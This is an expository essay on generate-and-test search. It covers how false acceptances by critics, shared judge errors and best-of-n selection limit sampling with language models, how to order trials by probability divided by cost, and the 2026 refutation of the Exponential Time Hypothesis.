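A critic can return counterexamples without being able to certify that a candidate is correct. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) describes such a critic. Language models can translate a planning problem, such as how many trucks to hire within a budget, into equations for a solver, but the equations may run without error and still describe the wrong problem. The critic changes a number in the problem, solves it again and compares the results. A larger budget cannot make the best plan worse, so if raising the budget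 from 200 to 401 worsens the best result from 3,540 to 3,890, the equations must be faulty, and the critic's report shows which quantity to examine.

Li and Hai's tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct sets of equations. An earlier method, which flags equations whose result barely changes when a number is changed drastically, flagged 54.9% of them. But Li and Hai's tests caught only 56.1% of the main kinds of error they planted, so equations that pass may still be wrong. The guarantee against false alarms also depends on someone having correctly identified what each number in the problem stands for. In trials where a language model did this, Li and Hai examined the flagged equations that had still produced the right final value, and only 23.2% of those flags came from a real fault in the equations.

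### When a wrong candidate passes

A loop that stops at the first accepted candidate will stop at a wrong one if the critic passes it. How often this happens depends on three quantities. The success rate p is the probability that a candidate is correct. The true acceptance rate t is the share of correct candidates that the critic passes, and the false acceptance rate f is the share of wrong ones that it passes. A fraction pt of all candidates is then both correct and accepted, while (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The probability that an accepted candidate is correct is therefore

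pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 1% of candidates are correct (p = 0.01), and the critic passes every correct candidate (t = 1) and 2% of the wrong ones (f = 0.02). Out of 10,000 candidates, it passes all 100 correct ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 100 of the 298 accepted candidates, or 34%, are correct.

More sampling does not raise this figure. Out of a million candidates, the critic passes 10,000 correct ones and 19,800 wrong ones, so 34% of those that pass are still correct. Sampling more only makes it more likely that at least one candidate passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact formula for a loop that draws N candidates and picks one of the accepted ones at random. The loop returns a correct answer with probability (pt/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s is the probability that the critic accepts a candidate. The first factor is the 34%, and the second approaches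 1 as N grows.

| Candidates drawn | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the loop returns a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 500 | 99% | 34% |

With 500 candidates, the generator has almost certainly produced a correct answer, yet the loop returns a wrong one about two times in three. Iyengar reports a similar gap in practice. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, eventually produced at least one correct answer to 98% of 128 mathematics problems, but its most frequent answer was correct for only about 43%.

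A second check can raise the share of accepted candidates that are correct, which more sampling cannot do. If it has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, it passes only about four of the 198 wrong candidates, and 96% of the candidates that pass both checks are correct. Each independent check multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 50, the ratio of its pass rate for correct candidates to its pass rate for wrong ones, so the odds go from 1:99 to 50:99 and then to 2,500:99. But if the second check passes the same 198 wrong candidates, the share stays at 34%. If it passes half of them, the share is 50%.

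Rejecting a correct candidate usually does less harm than accepting a wrong one, because the generator can produce another. But when the generator has only one attempt, a critic that rejects correct candidates can be worse than no critic. Iyengar studied an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) that repaired 32.5% of a set of real software bugs at its first attempt. Filtering its repairs through another language model lowered the share to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some repairs that worked.

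### Sampling against imperfect tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how false acceptances affected the language models of the time. Each model wrote at least 200 programs for each of the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval. The critic was the set of unit tests that comes with each task, which run a program on fixed inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. A much larger set of tests then determined whether the accepted programs were correct.

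Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Many of the weaker models, even with unlimited attempts, would have returned correct programs less often than GPT-4o, a stronger model, did with one. Some faults were simple. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

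Stroebl and his colleagues also asked how many attempts a model should make when wrong answers lose points. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one that passed the original tests lost up to eight, and giving up scored zero. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though attempts carried no penalty of their own.

If a wrong submission loses four points, submitting an accepted program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. Easy tasks yield a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go to harder tasks. There p is lower, so by the formula an accepted program is less likely to be correct. Continued sampling leaves the 34% unchanged in the earlier example, but across a mixture of tasks it increases the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

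Iyengar found that the false acceptance rate depends on the generator. Across 17 models, the HumanEval tests passed between 1.5% of the wrong programs (for Vicuna-7B, a weak model) and 31% (for GPT-4o), presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models fare worse, because they measured how many accepted programs are wrong, while Iyengar measured how many wrong programs the tests accept. For example, if a weak model succeeds 10% of the time with f = 0.015 and a strong one 90% of the time with f = 0.31, then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

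When a critic returns a score, the problem is partly calibration. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which score answers, on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed more wrong answers from a large model than from a small one. When he adjusted the pass mark so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed more wrong answers from the large model, which is what chance would produce. This adjustment is not possible with a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests, because they have no pass mark.

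### Juries that share their mistakes

Several language models can judge each answer, with the majority deciding whether to accept it. Iyengar tried this with eight judges and 100 answers to each MATH-500 problem. Of 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six judges. Each judge accepted about half of the wrong answers on average, so if their errors had been independent, only about 15% would have been accepted by at least six.

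Iyengar then compared a single judgement with the majority of nine, picking a judge at random each time. On MATH-500, the majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers instead of 93.1%, but also 53.4% of wrong ones instead of 50.7%. The share of problems for which the loop returned a correct answer changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. It raised the share of correct results by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates per question and by 4.8 with 64.

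The ceiling depends on the ratio f/t. More judgements lower it if they multiply the false acceptances by a larger factor than the true ones. A majority vote amplifies whatever most of the judges already believe, so it helps against scattered mistakes but can make mistakes that most judges share worse. It is therefore sensible to measure the errors on a sample of answers whose correctness is known before using nine judgements instead of one.

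### Agents that write their own checkers

Ready-made tests exist for few tasks, so an agent may have to write its own. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 222 tasks that involved calling software tools, changing the state of a simulated system, or repairing code. For each task, the model had to write a checker, a program that would pass or fail any proposed solution. The researchers then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden cases, of which 1,566 were valid solutions and the rest were mistakes or deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

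Each model's score is the percentage of valid solutions that its checkers accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones that they rejected, minus 100. A perfect checker scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0. The models scored from 10.6 to 62.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. Their checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones.

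Most of these false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. More sampling can make up for a checker that rejects many correct candidates, but not for one that rejects them all. Stroebl and colleagues mentioned in 2024 that a checker might reject every solution, but said it was unclear whether this happened in practice. In a separate set of trials with GPT-6 Astra, it happened in 68 to 75 of the 222 tasks, depending on the set-up.

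The faults were often small. In a simulated bank, one checker rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted actions left out a harmless look-up of the customer's past disputes, which the task allowed. Another used a list of keywords to count the office items in an order, and the list did not include headphones.

The agents had tested their checkers before submitting them, but they wrote the trial solutions themselves, with the same assumptions. An agent that believes a repair belongs in one particular file will write a checker that passes only repairs made there, and a trial solution that makes the repair there. In other cases, the agent submitted the checker without ever getting a valid solution to pass. Yin and colleagues suggest testing a checker on solutions that differ from the expected one in some permitted way, though they have not measured how much this helps.

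People make such mistakes too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from published benchmarks and dropped 45 because the official checkers were faulty. In 35 cases, the checker counted skipped tests as passes.

### Picking the highest score

A loop can also draw a fixed number of candidates, score them all and keep the best. This procedure, called best-of-n selection, favours candidates whose scores are too high. If ten candidates are equally good and their scores contain random errors, the winner is the one with the most favourable error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes a parallel in auctions, which economists call the winner's curse. Suppose an item is worth the same to everyone, and nine of ten bidders are as likely to overestimate its value as to underestimate it. The tenth bidder, who knows the true value, wins only when all the others guess low, about one time in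 500.

When the candidates differ in quality, the winner tends to be better than average but overrated. Suppose that true quality and the scoring error each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score among 100 candidates will be about 35 points above the average. Half of that lead is real and half is error, so picking the highest score still gives a candidate about 18 points better than average, but the score overstates its quality by about the same amount.

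A rule that accepts any apparent improvement has the same bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a change that makes a system one point worse, measured with an error whose standard deviation is one point. The change will look like an improvement about one time in six, and in those cases the measurement overstates the change's true effect by 1.53 points on average.

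Averaging several measurements of each candidate reduces the bias that comes from picking the highest score. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), on choosing between versions of the software around a language model, gives an upper bound on this bias that grows only slowly with the number of candidates. With one run per version, the winner among 10 to 30 versions could score too high by up to 0.05 or 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging four runs per version halves this bound. Measuring the winner again on fresh runs removes the bias from its estimated score, but doesn't recover a better version that was rejected.

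A scorer's average accuracy can be misleading because best-of-n depends only on how the scorer ranks the candidates for each problem, as *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) emphasises. For example, a judge that gave every answer to an easy question 9 out of 10 and every answer to a hard question 3 would agree quite well with true quality overall, but it would be useless for choosing between answers to the same question.

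With many candidates, the choice depends on an even smaller part of the scorer's behaviour. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate that with 64 candidates the winner comes from the top 1% of possible scores nearly half the time. They also show that, if quality has an upper limit and the scorer's errors are independent of quality, the effect of adding candidates depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors are normally distributed, the choice keeps improving, because very large errors are rare enough that an extreme score is still good evidence of quality. If very large errors are common enough, an extreme score probably reflects a huge error, and the choice eventually becomes no better than picking at random. If the errors are instead largest for the worst candidates, the choice can become worse than random even when the errors are normally distributed.

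Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in public data on 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as the full set. The six exceptions all involved writing code. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, choosing from two candidates worked best, and choosing from 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 5.9 percentage points. With three others, picking the highest-scoring program was worse than picking one at random. The researchers used half of the data to set a limit on the number of candidates and the other half to test it. In the six exceptions, the limit raised the share of correct programs by about nine percentage points compared with always picking the highest-scoring of 32.

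## The cost of a search and the best order of trials

If the critic never makes a mistake, the only harm in trying another candidate is the time and effort it takes. The solver then needs to know how many candidates it should expect to try and which to try first.

If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the solver needs an average of M = 1/p candidates. This is because the solver always tries one candidate, and with probability 1 − p that candidate fails and the search starts again, so M = 1 + (1 − p)M, which gives M = 1/p. The probability that k candidates all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 0.01, the solver needs 100 candidates on average, but 69 are enough for an even chance of finding a correct one.

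### Cheap checks and repeated candidates

If a candidate takes g seconds to generate and c seconds to check, and has probability p of being correct, the search takes (g + c)/p seconds on average. With p = 0.01, one second to generate and 20 seconds to check, the average is 2,100 seconds. A crude preliminary check can greatly reduce this. If it takes one second, passes every correct candidate and rejects 90% of the wrong ones, only 11% of candidates go on to the full check, and the average falls to 418 seconds. A preliminary check that never rejects a correct candidate saves time whenever it takes less than the duration of the full check multiplied by the share of candidates it rejects, which here is almost 18 seconds.

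A check that also rejects a tenth of the correct candidates would still reduce the average time to 462 seconds. But if each candidate took 1,000 seconds to generate, the same check would raise the average from 102,000 seconds to about 111,000, because it would discard one correct candidate in ten after the solver had spent the time to generate it.

The 1/p formula assumes that the generator may repeat candidates. If m of N candidates are correct and the generator picks at random, the solver needs N/m trials on average with repeats and (N + 1)/(m + 1) without them. When only one of a million settings opens the safe, the burglar can therefore cut the average to about half by recording the settings that fail. Without a record, there is a 37% chance that the safe is still locked after a million trials. If 100 settings worked, a record would save only about 1% of the trials, because he would need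 about 10,000 and would seldom repeat a setting.

Language models are more likely to give some answers than others, so they can repeat themselves even when there are a huge number of possible answers. *SWE-Trail* (2026) examined five independent attempts at each of a set of software issues. Later attempts changed fewer and fewer files that earlier ones had not, and even when all five failed, they had changed many of the same files. This overlap is a rough measure of repetition, because two different repairs can change the same file.

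### Probability divided by cost

Often a solver has several methods that differ in both cost and chance of success. Suppose method A costs $10 and succeeds with probability 0.5, while method B costs $2 and succeeds with probability 0.2. Starting with A costs $11 on average, because the solver spends $10 on A and, half the time, another $2 on B. Starting with B costs $10 on average, because the solver spends $2 on B and, 80% of the time, another $10 on A. The solver should therefore try B first, even though it is less likely to work. Either order succeeds 60% of the time.

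In general, trying A first has an expected cost of c_A + (1 − p_A)c_B, and trying B first has an expected cost of c_B + (1 − p_B)c_A. Comparing the two shows that A should go first when p_A/c_A is greater than p_B/c_B. Here the ratios are 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, so B should go first. The argument extends to a list of any length, because swapping two neighbours doesn't change the expected cost of the methods before them, and the solver reaches the methods after them only if both neighbours fail, whichever is tried first. Any list that is not in decreasing order of probability divided by cost therefore contains two neighbours that could be swapped to lower the expected cost of the search.

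Simon and the statistician Joseph Kadane based a theory of problem-solving search on this rule in 1975. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) traces the rule to an exercise in a 1957 book by the mathematician Richard Bellman, and notes that it is equivalent to a 1956 rule for scheduling jobs. The rule applies when any solution will do. Looking for the best of several options requires a different rule, which the economist Martin Weitzman worked out.

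The same reasoning gives an order for checks when a candidate has to pass all of them, except that the probability of rejection replaces the probability of success, as Geiger and Barnett show in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*. If one check takes 1 unit of effort and rejects 30% of candidates, and another takes 10 units and independently rejects 80%, the easier check should go first. The average effort per candidate is then 8 units instead of 10.2.

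Kadane and Simon's *Optimal Detection Search* extended the rule to an object hidden in one of several boxes, where a searcher may overlook it and have to look again. For example, a woman has left her keys in the study with probability 0.6 or in the kitchen with probability 0.4, and a look in the right room finds them half the time. Before she starts, the first look in the study has a 0.3 chance of finding them and the second a 0.15 chance. For the kitchen, the figures are 0.2 and 0.1. If every look takes the same time, she should try the study, the kitchen, the study again and then the kitchen again. Each failure makes it less likely that the keys are in that room, so alternating is better than finishing with one room first.

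The proof assumes that the cost of a trial doesn't depend on earlier trials. This assumption fails for a robot looking for an object, because the cost of the next viewpoint depends on where the robot stands. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026) still uses the ratio as a heuristic for such a robot.

A solver must also estimate the probabilities. *On the Sample Complexity of Finding Good Search Strategies* (Orponen and Greiner, 1990) shows that small errors in the estimates can drastically change which order seems best but have little effect on the cost of the search. If method B's true chance of success were 0.09 instead of 0.2, A should go first, but starting with B would raise the cost only from 11 to 11.1. The paper's formula for how many trials are enough to estimate the probabilities is very cautious. For these two methods as first described, it requires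 about 5,000 trials of each to come within 1 unit of the lowest cost with 95% confidence, even though the wrong order is only 1 unit worse.

### Buried treasure

Sometimes a solver can reach one option only through another. In Simon and Kadane's example, treasure may be buried at several sites in a field. The digger removes one slice of earth at a time, and each slice has its own cost and its own chance of revealing a chest. Always digging the reachable slice with the best ratio of chance to cost can be a very bad strategy, because a poor slice may lie on top of an excellent one.

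Three slices from an example by Geiger and Barnett show how to handle this. At one site, the top slice costs 10 to remove. It has a 10% chance of revealing a treasure, a 10% chance of showing that nothing lies below, and an 80% chance of leaving it unknown whether there is treasure below. The slice beneath costs 1 and has an 80% chance of revealing a treasure. At a second site, a single slice costs 4 and has a 10% chance of revealing a treasure.

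On its own, the top slice at the first site has a ratio of success probability to cost of 0.01, compared with 0.025 for the slice at the second site. But the digger can treat the two slices at the first site as a block. The block costs 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8 on average and succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74, so its ratio is about 0.069. A search that starts with the block costs 11.84 on average, compared with 13.72 for one that starts at the second site.

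Kadane and Simon proved that this works for any fixed constraints on the order. The best plan is to start with the block that has the highest ratio among those the digger could start with, then repeat with whatever remains. The hard part is finding that block. When each slice has at most one slice directly above it, the digger can repeatedly take the slice with the highest ratio and merge it with the one above. Orponen and Greiner report that finding the best order is NP-hard when a slice may lie beneath several others that must all go first. This means that a fast general method would also provide fast methods for a large family of other problems, and nobody has found a fast method for any of those.

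The best order may not be a fixed list. Geiger and Barnett give a case in which two deep slices each lie under two surface slices, and one of the surface slices covers both deep slices. Digging that shared slice may show that neither deep slice is worth reaching, so the digger should choose the next site only after seeing the result.

### When some problems are harder than others

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ applies to one problem with one success rate. If p is an average over problems of different difficulty, the formula overestimates how many of them repeated attempts will solve. For example, if half the problems in a collection have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, a single attempt succeeds 25.5% of the time on average. If every problem had a success rate of 25.5%, ten attempts each would solve 95% of them, but in the mixed collection ten attempts each solve 55%. By then almost all the easy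 problems have been solved and further progress depends on the hard ones, so even a hundred attempts each solve only 82% of the collection.

If the success rate per attempt varies evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the share still unsolved after k attempts each is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% unsolved, and 99 leave 1%. For a single problem with a 50% success rate per attempt, the chance of failing all nine attempts is only 0.2%.

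Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this effect with language models. They drew up to 10,000 independent answers to each problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 faults in real software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. If all the faults had been equally hard for DeepSeek's model, it would have solved 82% with ten attempts. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If those problems had been equally hard for it, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86%.

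Repeated attempts with a cheap model could still be good value. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the faults, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the competition problems, even in 10,000 attempts. These figures also depend on tests to recognise correct answers, and the true success rates would be lower if the tests accepted wrong ones.

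### Power laws and forecasts

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often improved along a smooth curve. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this was puzzling, because the chance of failure on each problem should fall exponentially with the number of attempts, k, as (1 − p)ᵏ. It did so in the data for 128 mathematics problems, but the share of problems unsolved fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law, k⁻ᵇ.

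They explain this by the very hard problems. They proved that if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near p = 0, the average follows a power law with exponent b. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. An even spread of success rates gives b = 1, and a smaller b means that more of the problems have success rates near zero. A later measurement of a small Llama model on HumanEval's programming tasks gave b = 0.34. With that exponent, halving the number of unsolved problems takes nearly eight times as many attempts.

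Schaeffer and colleagues used this to forecast the results of large samples from smaller ones. They fitted a curve to the success rates of single attempts and calculated the large-sample results from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method needed 100 to 10,000 times less computing than fitting the coverage curve directly.

The forecast relies on the assumed shape of the curve near zero, and a small sample gives little information about that shape. With 16 attempts, a problem with p = 0.001 and one with p = 0.0001 will both nearly always show no successes. With 1,000 attempts, the chances of solving them are 63% and 10%. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) used Brown and colleagues' data to calculate, without assuming a shape, which failure rates at 1,000 attempts would be compatible with the results of 16 attempts per problem.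 In their four cases, the highest compatible rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. Testing more problems with 16 attempts each would not remove this uncertainty, but more attempts per problem can. In one case, 64 attempts per problem almost determined the failure rate at 1,000, because a single hard problem accounted for nearly all the remaining failures.

Newer models solve many more problems on the first attempt, but the hardest problems still limit how much they gain from further attempts. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and produced a correct repair for 79% within eight. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have produced one for more than 99.9% within eight.

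The gain from retries also depends on how consistent a model's results are. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 security repairs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all four attempts for 138 repairs and on only some attempts for 44. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had mixed results on 92. With one attempt, DeepSeek was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6 Astra, but with four it was slightly ahead, at 73.6% against 72.8%. Switching to another model could help more than retrying the same one. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each solved between 193 and 198 repairs within four attempts, and together they solved 226.

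### Spreading attempts over many problems

A solver with several problems can also choose which one to attempt next. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies. In the first, the solver keeps attempting one problem until it succeeds, then moves to the next. In the second, it attempts every problem once, then repeats the round with those still unsolved.

They prove that going round the problems is the better policy at any budget if difficulty varies, attempts are independent and all solved problems count equally. The reasoning is the same as in the example of the lost keys. In the mixed collection with success rates of 0.5 and 0.01, the first attempt at a problem has a 25.5% chance of success. The chance falls to 17% after one failure and to under 3% after five, because the problem is probably one of the hard ones. Each failure therefore lowers the ratio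 of probability to cost, so another problem should come first.

Staying with each problem until it is solved is especially inefficient when the exponent b is below 1, which Meir and colleagues describe as the common case. The average number of attempts per problem is then infinite, and one problem eventually uses up most of the available attempts. On grade-school mathematics problems, a small Llama model solved 81% in the first round, but only 34% when it used the same number of attempts staying with each problem. On the SWE-bench Lite data from 2024, going round the problems reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. Going round has no advantage when there is only one problem to solve.

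### Computing power against selectivity

Computation can also go towards training a better generator. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds the number of attempts to a standard formula that relates a language model's errors to its size and the amount of text it learned from. This makes it possible to compare the benefit of using computation for training with that of using it for repeated attempts. According to the paper, planning for repeated attempts favours training a model on more text than the standard formula recommends for its size.

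The same choice divided researchers in computer chess. In their Turing lecture, published in 1976, Newell and Simon warned against relying on fast computers to make up for an unselective generator. If each position allows B moves, looking D moves ahead produces Bᴰ lines of play. They admitted that brute force could in theory produce good chess, but wrote that years of modest results had made it "a much less promising direction" than it once seemed. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which examined more than 100 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½.

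The match refuted the forecast, but it did not show that selectivity is useless, because Deep Blue was selective too. It searched some lines more deeply than others, and chess masters had helped its builders improve the way it scored positions. It also used alpha-beta pruning, a technique that Newell and Simon had discussed. Once a program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can drop that move without looking at the other replies. This never changes the final choice, but how much work it avoids depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. With 35 moves in each position and a search eight moves deep, counting each player's moves separately, there are about 2.3 trillion lines. If the program always tries the best move first, it has to examine only about 3 million of them.

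Newell and Simon's arithmetic is still correct. A computer 1,000 times faster can search only about two moves further ahead exhaustively, or nearly four with perfect pruning. Deep Blue's victory is poor evidence about human thought, because Kasparov, like other grandmasters, examined very few moves and still won one of the six games and drew three.

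## Whether checking a solution is easier than finding one

Generate-and-test is attractive because recognising a solution usually looks much easier than producing one. Anyone can check a finished jigsaw puzzle at a glance, even if it took all evening to assemble. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Canada and Leonid Levin in the Soviet Union turned this impression into an exact mathematical question, P versus NP, which is still open.

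### P, NP and a guest list

A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of size n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time critic can check proposed solutions. The critic must accept at least one candidate of polynomial length whenever the answer is yes, and reject every candidate whenever the answer is no. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the critic can solve the problem itself and ignore the candidate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

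Lance Fortnow gives the example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can easily check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

The central problem in NP is satisfiability. Suppose a host can invite Ann, Bob and Carol, under four conditions:

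1. At least one of them comes.
2. They do not all come.
3. Ann comes only if Bob does.
4. Carol comes only if Ann does.

Each condition is a clause, a list of alternatives joined by "or". The third, for example, means "Ann stays away or Bob comes". The question is whether any guest list satisfies every clause.

| Guests | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Breaks condition 1 |
| Ann | Breaks condition 3 |
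| Bob | Meets all four |
| Carol | Breaks condition 4 |
| Ann and Bob | Meets all four |
| Ann and Carol | Breaks condition 3 |
| Bob and Carol | Breaks condition 4 |
| All three | Breaks condition 2 |

With n possible guests there are 2ⁿ lists. Thirty guests give about a billion lists, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a computer can check a single list drawn from 300 guests against a few thousand conditions in a fraction of a second.

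A fast way to answer the yes-or-no question could also be used to find a list. The host could put Ann on the list and ask whether the conditions can still be met, keep her if they can and drop her if not, and then do the same for Bob and Carol. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. Tens of thousands of problems share this property, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of NP.

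### Beating exhaustive search

Even if P and NP differ, there could be methods far better than exhaustive search. Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies* gives one informal version of the problem as whether trying an exponential number of possibilities one by one is ever essentially the best method.

A solver can easily avoid some of the 2ⁿ trials needed to test every setting of n variables. In the version called 3-SAT, each clause has at most three variables. A clause with three variables rules out one of their eight settings, so a solver can pick such a clause, try only the other seven, and go on to the next. This takes at most about 7 to the power n/3 trials, or 1.91ⁿ. For 100 variables, that is about 86 times fewer than 2ⁿ. By 2026 the best algorithms for 3-SAT needed only about 1.31ⁿ steps. The saving shrinks as clauses get longer. With ten variables per clause, the same method takes about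 1.9998ⁿ trials.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit to such savings. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis was that there is a fixed base b greater than 1 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least bⁿ steps in the worst case. The strong version was that for any base c below 2, such as 1.99, cⁿ steps are not always enough once clauses are sufficiently long. Exhaustive search would then be nearly the best possible method for formulas with long clauses. In 2024 Beame wrote in *CSE 599I Course Notes* that the best known algorithms for satisfiability still barely improved on brute force.

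Both hypotheses turned out to be false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic posted its own the next day, in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found Anthropic's core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The number of steps is at most 2 raised to the power

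C × n × log log n / √(log n),

where C is a constant. As n grows, this exponent becomes negligible compared with n, which is what o(n) in the title means, so the running time eventually falls below bⁿ for every b greater than 1. The decline is very slow. With C left out and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is n for 65,536 variables, and it falls to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷.

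Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm counts a formula's satisfying assignments without listing them. If a formula splits into two halves that share no variables, a solver can count the solutions of each half and multiply, which takes two searches of size 2 to the power n/2 instead of one of size 2ⁿ. Usually the parts do share variables and have to agree on their values. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how the method handles this. It stores each part as a table with its own copies of the shared variables, then rewrites the requirement that the copies agree as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which is quick to calculate in its own order. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the procedure. Each additional level divides the exponent by about √2 but squares the number of tables needed, which is where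 the √(log n) comes from. The method is not generate-and-test, because it never proposes an assignment and tests it.

Nobody will run these algorithms on real formulas. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of OpenAI's two versions is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer. Majdoddin improved Anthropic's algorithm for formulas with as many clauses as variables, which lowered the size at which it would overtake the best known methods from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. He also estimated that no algorithm on the same grid pattern can gain anything on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

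Simpler proofs of the refutation soon followed. John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. They say the main ideas are their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to explore constructions and formalise their sketches.

### What lost its support

Researchers had used the two hypotheses to derive many other claims that problems are hard. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, lists several:

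- Finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes exponential time.
- Finding a group of k mutual friends takes roughly nᵏ steps, so trying every group is essentially the best method.
- Given n long lists of zeros and ones, finding two that never have a 1 in the same place takes roughly n² steps, as many as comparing every pair.

Fortnow points out that a claim can be true even if the hypothesis behind it is false. The first claim, however, is also false. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the refutation also gives a subexponential algorithm for finding the largest group of mutual strangers. Swapping friends and strangers turns this into an algorithm for finding the largest group of mutual friends.

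The same paper shows why the gain doesn't extend to every problem in NP. If the chosen people must also form a connected network, the natural translation into satisfiability needs about n log n variables instead of n. Putting n log n into the new bound gives an exponent larger than n, so nothing is gained. Fortnow says the new algorithm also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of n cities. The best known methods for it still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

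*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recovers many of the lost results using a weaker hypothesis from 1990. That hypothesis rules out a running time of 2 to the power n⁰·⁹⁹, or the same expression with any other fixed power below 1 in place of 0.99. The new algorithm doesn't refute it, because the algorithm is slower than any of these once n is large enough. For example, a result that used to rule out any exponent growing more slowly than √n now rules out only exponents such as n⁰·⁴⁹. Brunner and colleagues also note that if clauses can have any length, it is still unknown whether any algorithm beats 2ⁿ by an exponential factor.

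### Why P versus NP is still open

The new running time is still far greater than any polynomial, so it does not show that P equals NP. A proof that P and NP differ would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including ones that nobody has thought of. A journal article published in 2025 claimed to do this by showing that satisfiability requires exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

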